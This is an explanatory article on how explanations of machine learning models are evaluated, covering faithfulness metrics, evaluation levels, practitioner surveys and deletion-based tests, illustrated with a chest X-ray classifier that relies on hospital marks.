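# How explanations of AI models are evaluated, and whether the scores measure what developers and testers need

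## What an explanation of an AI model is, and the three ways to evaluate one

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out why AI models produce the outputs they do. This is hard because nobody writes a modern model's rules by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and anyone with access can inspect those numbers but can't read them as reasons. Researchers have developed hundreds of methods for producing explanations. An explanation is any output meant to tell a person, or another AI system, why a model behaves as it does. Other research tries to score explanations so that developers can tell good ones from bad ones, but whether the scores measure anything developers need is disputed.

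### A classifier that relies on the wrong part of the image

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and tested them on X-rays from a third system in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on new images from those systems but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

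Much of the home advantage came from differences between the hospitals rather than from signs of disease in the lungs. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined test. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, and its heatmaps highlighted the corners, where technicians place a metal token when they take the X-ray.

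To test whether networks would use this, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia, but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rates at both hospitals were equal, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the fault raised the network's score at the training hospitals to 0.899, while its score in Indiana fell to 0.641.

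A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in real use, is called a spurious correlation. Such patterns are common in medical imaging. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors use the drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a model that detects drains finds patients who have already been diagnosed.

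In a simpler version of the pneumonia case, the classifier's only fault is that it raises its score whenever one hospital's mark appears in the corner of the image. The model has excellent test results, and the engineer has no idea that anything is wrong. What could the engineer learn from an explanation?

### The kinds of explanation

The most familiar kind is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for how much it mattered to the output. For an image, the numbers usually appear as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. There are several ways to get them:

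- Gradient methods calculate how much the pneumonia score would move if each pixel became very slightly brighter.
- LIME hides random patches of the image, records the score each time, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. A patch's weight in the formula is its attribution.
- SHAP takes the Shapley value from game theory: it averages the change in score that a feature brings when it joins the others, over every order in which the features could join.

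An invented example shows how SHAP calculates attributions. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.1 to an X-ray with neither the hospital's mark nor a shadow on the lung, 0.6 with the mark alone, 0.2 with the shadow alone and 0.8 with both. The mark raises the score by 0.5 if it is added first and by 0.6 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average, 0.55. The shadow raises the score by 0.1 or 0.2, so its attribution is 0.15. The two attributions sum to 0.7, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither. An engineer who saw them would have found that the classifier relies more on the mark than on the shadow.

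Finding a counterfactual example means searching for the smallest change to the input that changes the model's output. Here, the example would be the same X-ray with the mark erased, which the model now classifies as healthy.

Other methods examine the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct that activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People then try to name each feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly, and one might be "metal token in corner". A circuit is a small set of internal components that together carry out some behaviour. Researchers find it by disabling or swapping components and keeping the ones that affect the behaviour. A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, either before giving it (a chain of thought) or afterwards. The pneumonia classifier outputs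 only a number, but a model that handles both images and text could write "shadow in the lower left lung" even when its answer was based on the metal token.

Research has moved from the earlier items on this list toward the later ones. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. Feature importance scores were the most common output, at 27%, and heatmaps were at 21%. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 papers from 2023 and 2024. Concept-based methods, which include sparse autoencoders, were the most common, at 31%. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies circuits, was at 19%, and feature attribution was at 18%. The shares from this second survey are rough because the categories overlap and the language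 model matched human answers on 88% of a sample of only 25 questions.

### The property and the metric that stands for it

One heatmap of the faulty classifier (Map A) might highlight the corner, while another (Map B) highlights the lungs. Map A is faithful, meaning it reflects what the model computes. Map B is plausible, meaning it looks right to people.

A metric is a procedure that turns an explanation into a number. The number is at best a proxy for a property such as faithfulness or plausibility, something easier to measure than the property itself. One common metric compares the highlighted pixels with a radiologist's outline of the diseased area, and it gives Map B a high score and Map A zero. Another blanks out the highlighted pixels and records how far the model's output falls, which favours Map A. A paper can report either number as evidence of explanation quality, but an engineer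 who used the first to choose between the maps would pick Map B, which hides the model's fault.

Evaluators who agree on which property to measure still have to choose a metric. For heatmaps, Moshkovitz and colleagues point to three families of faithfulness test: scrambling the model's internal numbers, altering the input, and retraining the model on altered data. Each measures a different part of faithfulness, and an explanation method can pass one and fail another.

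### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out the standard way to sort these tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that people need explanations when they cannot fully write down what they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every way a medical classifier might fail, so no accuracy test covers them all, but an explanation gives someone a chance to notice a failure the tests missed. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests into three levels by how close each comes to this real use of an explanation.

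**Application-grounded evaluation** tests explanations with real users on the real task. For the X-ray classifier, testers would give the model to the engineers who must decide whether it can go to a new hospital, with heatmaps for only some of them. They would then count how many engineers in each group find the corner mark and measure how well the repaired models perform in Indiana. The group without heatmaps is essential. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, warn that measuring a model before and after a repair does not show that explanations helped, since competent engineers might have fixed it anyway. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want testers to measure how much explanations written by other humans help, as a further comparison. This kind of evaluation is slow and expensive, but it directly measures whether explanations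 help people do the task.

**Human-grounded evaluation** still uses people but simplifies the task so that volunteers can replace experts. In the crudest version, they see two explanations and choose the better one, and for the faulty classifier they might well choose Map B. In forward simulation, which is more demanding, they see an explanation and an X-ray and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Someone who has understood that a mark in the corner means a high score can do this without medical training. In a third version, they also see the output and must say what would have to change in the image to reverse it. None of these tasks involves searching for a fault, whereas an engineer in practice doesn't know that there is one, let alone which images to look at.

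**Functionally-grounded evaluation** scores explanations with a formula instead of testing them with people. The outline-matching and pixel-blanking scores are of this kind. A computer can run them on thousands of X-rays overnight, which explains much of their popularity. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate after experiments with people have validated that kind of explanation. They also accept them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Without that earlier validation, a good pixel-blanking score is evidence about pixels and model outputs, but we can only guess whether the explanation would help the engineer find the mark.

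Under the framework, the evaluation should match the claim, so a user study isn't always better than a formula. Testing whether an explanation helps engineers find faults requires volunteers, but testing whether an algorithm computes the same attributions in a tenth of the time doesn't.

### How many properties and metrics there are

Nauta and colleagues reviewed the literature on what makes an explanation good and identified twelve properties. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the X-ray classifier.

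| Property | What it concerns | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Faithfulness to the model | The map marks the corner, because the model relies on it |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | The map also marks any other region that affects the score |
| Consistency | Same input, same explanation | Two runs on one X-ray give one map |
| Continuity | Similar inputs, similar explanations | A slightly brighter X-ray gives nearly the same map |
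| Contrastivity | Difference from the explanation of another outcome | The map for "pneumonia" differs from the map for "healthy" |
| Covariate complexity | Whether its units make sense to people | "Metal token" instead of 400 separate pixels |
| Compactness | Size | One small region lights up |
| Composition | Format | A heatmap over the X-ray instead of a list of numbers |
| Confidence | Stated certainty | The map comes with a margin of error |
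| Context | Relevance to the user's needs | The engineer learns which hospital uses the token |
| Coherence | Agreement with prior knowledge and belief | The map marks the lungs, as a radiologist would expect |
| Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it | The engineer erases the token and gets a new map |

In this example, no explanation of the faulty classifier can be both correct and coherent. Researchers have tended to favour coherence. Of the 312 papers, a third offered only hand-picked examples, and about a fifth ran a study with users. About 58% measured something quantitatively, but the largest group of these, 73 papers, measured only one property, often coherence.

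A later review, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on the automated level. It screened 1,459 papers and kept the 362 that proposed a new metric or a variant of one. These papers contained more than 400 metrics, many nearly identical, which the review merged into 41. It also used seven properties instead of twelve. Eighteen of the 41 metrics directly target faithfulness, and twelve target plausibility. Twenty-five apply to feature attribution, but the review found only two that had been used on explanations in natural language. This gap is a problem because models now write so many of their own explanations.

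Few of the 41 metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good. Dembinsky and colleagues catalogued the metrics but did not test them against each other, so a metric's inclusion is no evidence that it works. The two lists also don't settle the vocabulary. Stumpf and colleagues include a count by the philosopher Timo Speith, who found nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications, with many synonyms and overlaps.

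*Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, makes a simpler distinction. It reviews studies of explainable recommendation systems, the kind that suggest films or products, and separates system correctness, whether researchers built the system to their own specification, from system effectiveness, whether it works as intended in the real world. The studies strongly favoured tests of correctness in this sense, which differs from the table's. Heatmap software could meet its specification, colouring every pixel by its gradient, and still not help any engineer notice the corner mark. CSET cautions that the imbalance may not hold outside recommendation systems, though the habits that Nauta and colleagues found look similar.

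### Why there is rarely a right answer to check against

Checking a diagnosis is straightforward in principle, because later tests can settle whether the patient had pneumonia. There is no equivalent record of why the model gave its score. Researchers can inspect all 6,963,081 adjustable numbers in the network that Zech and colleagues used, but none is labeled "hospital". A radiologist's outline of the disease reflects the radiologist's reason for the diagnosis, which may differ from the model's.

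An explanation alone cannot show whether the model is sound and the explanation method accurate. A heatmap over the lungs might come from a sound model and an accurate method, or from a faulty model and a method that misses the fault. A heatmap over the corner might be an accurate picture of a faulty model or an inaccurate picture of a sound one. Dembinsky and colleagues make this point with a similar pair of heatmaps. The same problem arises when comparing models. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) study groups of models that perform about equally well, and note that explanations can vary with the method that produces them. Two different heatmaps may therefore reflect two different models or only two different methods.

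Sometimes there may be no single right explanation. Zech and colleagues divided images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Even with the metal token covered, the network could still identify the hospital from most other regions, perhaps because of how the scanner or software processed the image, so several quite different heatmaps of that network would be defensible.

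Testers can get around the problem by planting a known clue in the data. For example, they can add a mark to the X-rays of sick patients, train a model on the data, and check whether the explanation picks out the mark. This works only if the model learned to use the mark. If it still relies on the lungs, a heatmap over the lungs is correct, but the tester will count it as wrong. Nauta and colleagues therefore insist on first checking what the model learned, for instance by confirming near-perfect accuracy on data where the planted rule gives the answer.

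## What developers and testers need explanations for

People who build and check models have several different jobs, and an explanation such as a heatmap of the pneumonia classifier can help with one but be useless for another.

### Six tasks

The hardest job is probably noticing a fault that nobody suspects. The classifier's test results are excellent, so the engineer has no reason to check the corners of the images or to single out any image. If the hospital's mark appears in one X-ray in fifty, an engineer who looks at twenty randomly chosen heatmaps has only a 33% chance of seeing a marked image, however faithful the heatmaps are. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that earlier evaluations mostly skipped this problem because they showed people only cases that contained the fault.

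Once the engineer knows that something is wrong, they need to find the cause. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a seminar report, describes how software testers work backwards from a failed test to the defect behind it, and then to the mistake that introduced the defect. For the classifier, the failed test is the poor score in Indiana, and the defect is its reliance on the mark. The mistake was training it on data in which nearly all the pneumonia cases came from one hospital. A heatmap could reveal the reliance on the mark, but not what was in the training set. How much an explanation helps also depends on the type of cause. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), feature attributions could reveal a spurious background but couldn't conclusively separate mislabelled training examples from normal ones.

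Engineers also have to clear sound models without raising false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a hospital group reviews 100 classifiers, ten of which rely on a mark. Heatmaps lead the reviewers to nine of those ten, but also look suspicious for 18 of the 90 sound models. Two-thirds of the 27 alarms are false, and somebody has to investigate all 27. It can also be hard to tell whether an alarm about a single model is false. In interviews for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), an image-model practitioner said that when a colleague points to a few bad heatmaps, nobody has grounds for deciding whether they show a real pattern or noise.

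Developers and testers also need to predict what the model will do with untested inputs. Suppose the classifier will be used at a hospital whose technicians don't use a mark. An engineer who knows that the mark raises the score can predict that sick patients there will get scores that are too low. Knowing only that the corner matters wouldn't be enough to predict the direction of the errors. Many heatmaps show only where the model is sensitive, so a signed attribution, like the 0.55 that SHAP gave the mark in the earlier example, would be more useful here.

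Then someone has to choose a repair and check that it worked. Developers of machine learning systems usually change the training data rather than the code, according to *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), so it helps if the explanation points to something in the data. The engineer might crop the corners out of every image, but Zech and colleagues found that their network could also recognise the hospital from most other regions. Balancing the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals helped in Indiana but lowered the network's score at the training hospitals, so an engineer who checked only the in-house score would undo the repair.

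The remaining job is to give evidence to a reviewer, such as a hospital's safety committee. The committee has no time to learn how SHAP works and would probably get more from a set of X-rays shown with and without the mark, with the model's score beside each. A plausible but unfaithful heatmap does the most damage here, because it might lead the committee to approve the faulty model.

### How a tester's needs differ from a developer's

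*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) explains that machine learning researchers use "testing" to mean estimating a model's accuracy, while software testers use it to mean checking how a system behaves and finding its faults. The pneumonia classifier passes the first kind of test at its home hospitals but would fail the second.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) sorts the people involved with a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders design and train the model, breakers check that it behaves as it should, and consumers use its outputs. Breakers include doctors and other domain experts, product managers, and auditors who check legal compliance, and they may know little about machine learning. One person can have several roles, and builders also test their own models, but the division is a good guide to what a tester needs.

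A developer wants an explanation to identify a cause they can change. "The model relies on the metal token" is a good answer because the developer can change the data and retrain. If the explanation is wrong, the retrained model will perform no better in Indiana, and the developer will have lost some time. A tester often can't retrain anything and may see only the model's inputs and outputs. The tester needs to judge whether the model should go into use, which requires finding out how many patients the fault affects and how badly.

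That second question has no obvious answer. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), which combines studies of more than 4,700 practitioners, found that they struggle to set testing criteria because no model is always right and it is hard to define which mistakes are acceptable. A tester who learns that the mark adds half a point to a patient's score still has to decide whether to block the release.

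Coverage matters more to testers than to developers, because a tester who passes a model vouches for behaviour that nobody has looked at. A developer chasing one fault can ignore the rest of the model. But *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that developers also need completeness when they validate a model, while regular users need an explanation that is easy to interpret and has few details.

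### What practitioners do with explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, the best-known study of who uses explanations. The first of their two groups was about twenty data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools. Asked about their difficulties, most said they struggled to debug poor performance. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which regions of the data it handled worst and which features they could drop. They also hoped explanations would help them monitor models after release, as the incoming data changed, and get models through internal audits, which financial firms require for every model they deploy.

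The second group was about thirty people who described how their organisations used explanations. The most common users were machine learning engineers, who mostly used them to check models before release. Very few organisations showed explanations to people affected by the model's decisions. Of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list in detail, five served engineers, including two quality assurance teams. The organisations compared explanations using formulas, such as one that checks whether the attributions add up to the model's output. Bhatt and colleagues do not list anyone in the eight deployments as judging explanations by whether an engineer found or fixed a problem.

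One company in the study builds models that recognise drivers' facial expressions. Its engineers found heatmaps useful on tiny datasets, where they could work out which videos the model wrongly classified as smiles, and why. The heatmaps also exposed the same kind of problem as in the pneumonia example. A detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. But the company had 100 million frames of video, and its engineers could not combine the heatmaps into anything meaningful. Faces move around the frame, so averaging the heatmaps produces a blur. Averaging might work better for chest X-rays, which are more uniform.

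Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations generally treat domain experts' judgment as the standard for a correct explanation. At one firm that serves lenders, risk analysts check before launch that the model uses the same features a human would. The firm found that LIME's explanations clashed with intuition. That might be a defect in LIME, which is known to vary with its sampling, or the first sign of a fault in the model. A firm that picks its explanation method by how well it matches intuition risks picking Map B, the heatmap that highlights the lungs. The engineers in the study who used explanations well treated a clash with intuition as a reason to investigate.

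Hong and colleagues' interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies show in more detail how builders work. Builders often work with breakers to write test cases, which are inputs for which everyone agrees what the model should do. They also look for edge cases, where the model is uncertain or might behave oddly. Many had tried LIME or SHAP to find out why a case went wrong, but they were generally uneasy about these tools. One data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed from run to run, and found SHAP more consistent but still not consistent enough.

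Several needs raised in these interviews go beyond explaining one output of one model. Builders constantly compare models, old against new or one set of features against another, but had no established tools for doing so. After release, they need to find the root cause of a failure, which may lie outside the model. One interviewee described a bug caused by reusing the previous settings when deploying a model. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model's output would not have shown where those settings came from.

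A more recent study found much less use of explanation methods. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product owners who build or manage article recommendation systems at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. Nobody reported that their organisation explicitly used explanation algorithms, although one guessed that the team's engineers "probably use everything". Engineers mostly debugged manually, by picking a few users and checking their recommendations, or by looking at what similar users had read. Three organisations had dashboards that let editors see what the recommender was doing.

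The dashboards and reviews did catch faults. At one organisation, the recommender attached an article about Holocaust Memorial Day to a report of arson attacks at a synagogue in New York, and the editors objected. An accuracy score would probably miss this, because the two articles are similar in content. It took a tester who knew the subject to see the problem. Engineers gave practical reasons for not going beyond these checks, including awkward data infrastructure and a lack of time. One data science team had four people and no specialists. Kareem and colleagues still think explanations could help these teams monitor bugs and talk to editors, but the interviews offer little direct evidence for this, because hardly anyone had tried them.

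### Which properties experts say matter

For *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainable AI (32 researchers and three data scientists) which properties an explanation should have. Each expert considered one imagined application, such as medical diagnosis or loan approval, and rated the importance of twelve properties from 1 to 5 for several uses of explanations. Two of those uses are close to the jobs of developers and testers. "Model improvement" includes debugging, and only experts with experience building models rated it. "Model auditing" includes checks for legal compliance.

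| Property | Meaning | Model improvement | Model auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | True to how the model works | 4.61 | 4.54 |
| Stability | Consistent for similar cases | 4.27 | 3.83 |
| Uncertainty | Reflects the model's confidence | 4.24 | 4.00 |
| Translucence | Open about the explanation's own limits | 4.06 | 4.43 |
| Comprehensibility | Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Covers everything the model uses | 3.67 | 4.37 |
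| Actionability | Helps decide what to do next | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Compactness | Gives only what is necessary | 3.42 | 3.03 |
| Interactivity | Answers follow-up questions | 3.33 | 3.89 |
| Coherence | Fits what the user already knows | 3.18 | 2.97 |
| Novelty | Tells the user something new | 2.88 | 2.37 |
| Personalization | Fits the user's preferences | 2.67 | 2.57 |

Faithfulness ranked first both for improving a model and for auditing it. Stability ranked second for improving a model, while completeness and openness about limits were rated higher for auditing, which fits the difference between developers and testers fairly well. Faithfulness also ranked first for auditing, with a rating of 4.78, in a separate survey of 32 online workers with investing experience.

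Some of the low ratings are surprising. Novelty came second to last for improving a model and last for auditing, even though noticing an unsuspected fault means learning something new. Perhaps the experts imagined an engineer who already knew about the fault and wanted to find its cause. Actionability is supposed to help people decide what to do, but it also rated lower than one would expect. Liao and colleagues suggest that more specific properties may already capture what people need from it. Coherence came near the bottom, although the organisations Bhatt and colleagues interviewed mostly judged explanations by whether they agreed with experts.

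These ratings are opinions about imagined tasks. Nobody in the survey used an explanation to repair a model, so a rating of 4.27 for stability does not show that stable explanations help engineers find more faults. Liao and colleagues warn that their sample was small and that opinions may not match behavior. They still suggest using the ratings to compare methods, by scoring each method on every property, weighting each score by the property's importance for the intended use, and comparing the totals. The totals would depend on the quality of the metrics, and several properties, including openness about limits, had no established metric.

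### How researchers and practitioners check explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, 77% of which proposed a new explanation method. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, so the property researchers tested most often is also the experts' top priority. Only 11% claimed to include a user study, and 4% a simulated one. Yet 76% claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model, improving its performance or identifying a spurious correlation. Most of these benefits must therefore rest on the researchers' own experiments, which didn't test whether anyone else could get the same benefit from the explanation.

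The language model that classified the papers recorded what they claimed, without judging the quality of the tests. The 11% figure also covers only core machine learning research, so it doesn't represent everyone who studies explanations. In smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference, about 19% of papers claimed user studies, and such studies are more common still in research on human-computer interaction.

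Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explanation methods. They received 43 responses, excluded nine from people who had used only models simple enough to read directly, and analysed the other 34. Respondents described a recent project and could choose several answers to most questions. Just over half had wanted to debug or improve a model. Feature attribution was the most common type of method, but the 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques. Respondents tended to choose a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), while only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it.

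When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, 44.1% of respondents said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 38.2% had run sanity checks and 35.3% had used a quantitative metric. Four people had run a user study. Another eight had not checked at all, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet 26 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly, and only one said it had not helped at all. Since 15 and 26 add up to 41, at least seven people must have given both answers. The method may really have helped them, because an engineer can follow a lead from a heatmap and confirm the fault by other means without scoring the heatmap. But they may also have felt helped by a wrong explanation, and earlier research has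 found that data scientists misuse and over-trust these tools.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for real work. The survey doesn't establish this, since it didn't ask people why they avoided metrics, and about a third had used one. Still, their proposal to treat a property such as stability as a hypothesis is sensible. Researchers would choose a task, measure how well people do it with explanations of varying stability, and use the stability score as a proxy only if it predicts people's performance.

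### Who answers these surveys

Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who have given up on explanations are unlikely to volunteer for a survey about them. Their sample is also skewed toward academia, where 24 of the 34 respondents worked, while only six worked in industry. The respondents' answers about debugging may therefore reflect research projects more than products.

The interview studies have similar problems. In the study by Bhatt and colleagues, Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells explanation software, interviewed the first group. Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI. The study's finding that engineers are the main users of explanations therefore describes organisations that were already interested, and doesn't mean that most engineers use explanations. Hong and colleagues started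 with their own contacts, invited people with experience of interpretability problems or of communicating model results, and asked them to suggest others. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) is based on interviews with 26 practitioners who all used explanation methods regularly. A sample like that is good for learning what annoys users, but it can't show how many people find the methods worth using.

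Studies on broader subjects should attract a wider range of participants, and their results are mixed. In *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024), which covers model quality in general, developers described isolating bad cases, such as irrelevant search results, and using explanations to diagnose them. The news engineers mostly did not use explanations. Both accounts can be true, because companies and products differ so much.

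The news study's 15 participants, all from one industry, can't represent engineers in general, and recommending articles is very different from diagnosing pneumonia. But Kareem and colleagues selected participants based on their jobs and, before asking about explainable AI, asked them to recall a recent occasion when they had to debug a model. This order avoided prompting the engineers to mention explanations, and they mostly described checking by hand.

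## Faithfulness tested by removing parts of the input

Most automated tests of faithfulness are versions of the pixel-blanking test on which Map A, the heatmap of the corner, scored higher. The tester erases the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's output changes.

### Deletion and insertion curves

An early test of this kind appeared in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). It overwrites 9-by-9-pixel squares with random values, starting with the squares that the heatmap ranks highest, and compares the fall in the model's score with the fall when the squares go in random order. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two widely used versions, called deletion and insertion. Deletion works like this:

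1. Record the model's score for the intact image.
2. Set the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest to a constant value and record the new score.
3. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is gone.
4. Plot the score against the share of the image removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the score collapsed early. Insertion instead starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of importance, so a large area is good.

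The invented X-ray from the SHAP example scored 0.8 with both the mark and the shadow, 0.6 with the mark alone, 0.2 with the shadow alone and 0.1 with neither. Suppose the image has five equal regions, one containing the mark, one containing the shadow and three that don't affect the score. Map A ranks the mark first and the shadow second, while Map B ranks the shadow first and the mark last.

| Share of image removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
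|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, following Map A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score, following Map B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Each step covers a fifth of the image, so its area is 0.2 times the average of the scores at its two ends. For Map A the total is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.19. For Map B it is 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.35) = 0.57. Map A's lower total is much better, as it should be. Map A also does better on insertion, with 0.69 against 0.25 for Map B, if the blurred starting image scores 0.1.

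Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on human opinion, unlike comparison with an outline drawn by a person. They used the metrics to compare their own heatmap method, RISE, with others on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. RISE had the best deletion score, 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which builds heatmaps from a network's later layers. It also had the best insertion score. These results are perhaps unsurprising, because RISE makes its heatmaps much as the test scores them, by hiding parts of the image and recording the model's output, although RISE chooses the parts at random.

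### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Some explanations don't rank every part of the input. They only select a part, such as the words in a film review that made a model call it positive. For these, the ERASER benchmark of 2020 introduced two simpler metrics. If s(x) is the model's score for the input x, and R is the selected part:

- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

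High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's score depended on R. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when it is low, since R alone then nearly reproduces the original score. For the X-ray, an explanation that selects the mark has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An explanation that selects the shadow does worse on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.6.

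Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also tests the size of the attributions. The tester makes many changes to the input, uses the attributions to predict how much each change will lower the score, and averages the squared errors:

- infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

When a change removes whole features, the predicted fall in the score is the sum of their attributions. SHAP gave the mark 0.55 and the shadow 0.15. Removing the mark lowers the score by 0.6, removing the shadow lowers it by 0.2, and removing both lowers it by 0.7. SHAP's errors are therefore 0.05, 0.05 and 0, and its infidelity is about 0.002. An explanation that gave all 0.7 to the shadow would have an infidelity of about 0.2. A related metric, faithfulness correlation, is calculated by removing random groups of features and correlating their summed attributions with the actual falls.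 This correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the attributions.

### When removing an important feature changes nothing

All of these metrics depend on three assumptions. The first is that if a model relies on a feature, removing the feature will change the output. The second is that a tester can simulate removal by overwriting part of the input. The third is that the resulting change reflects the feature's role in the model rather than a side effect of the overwriting. A good score is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that all three hold.

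In some very simple models, removing an important feature does not change the output. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it finds either of two features, A or B, and 0 otherwise. If an input has both, removing either one leaves the output at 1. An explanation that selects only A therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as one that selects something the model ignores. But selecting A gives perfect sufficiency, because the model still outputs 1 when given only A.

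Deletion does a little better because it removes features cumulatively, and the output falls once both A and B are gone. With five regions, a map that ranks A and B at the top has an area of 0.3. A map that ranks A first and B last has an area of 0.9, the same as a map that ranks both at the bottom, so finding only one of the two features doesn't improve the score.

Infidelity depends on what the tester chooses to remove. SHAP gives A and B 0.5 each, which seems fair. If the tester removes one feature at a time, SHAP predicts that the output will fall by 0.5, but it doesn't change, so SHAP's infidelity is 0.25. An explanation that gives both features zero has a perfect infidelity of 0. If the tester also removes both features together, SHAP scores better, with an infidelity of 0.17 compared with 0.33 for the explanation that gives both zero.

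Real models have this kind of redundancy too. The network that Zech and colleagues trained could recognise the hospital from most regions of an X-ray, so a heatmap that highlights the metal token could be correct and still get a poor deletion score.

### When the altered image looks like nothing in training

Overwriting pixels removes information, but the replacement pixels can also affect the model's output. Petsiuk and colleagues warned about this when they introduced the deletion and insertion tests. If the tester restores an oval region on a plain background, the classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, which has fewer sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

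Choosing a filler is especially hard for medical images. Healthy lung is dark on an X-ray, and pneumonia makes patches of it lighter. Black filler could look like healthy lung, while mid-grey filler could look like more disease. The same heatmap might get very different deletion scores depending on the filler.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the problem can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the images, so most of the original fall must have come from showing the classifier a kind of image it hadn't been trained on.

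Deletion tests measure how a model responds to damaged images, which is part of its behavior, but an engineer wants to know how it responds to actual X-rays. How much this difference matters depends on the feature removed. Many ordinary X-rays have no mark in the corner, so carefully erasing the mark produces a realistic image, while covering a lung with a grey rectangle produces an image unlike any patient's X-ray.

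### Retraining after removal

To fix this, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester makes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the top 10% of pixels in each image with filler, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The tester then repeats this with larger percentages. Since the new network has seen the filler in training, the filler should no longer confuse it. If accuracy still falls sharply, the replaced pixels must have contained information that the network couldn't find elsewhere.

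Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

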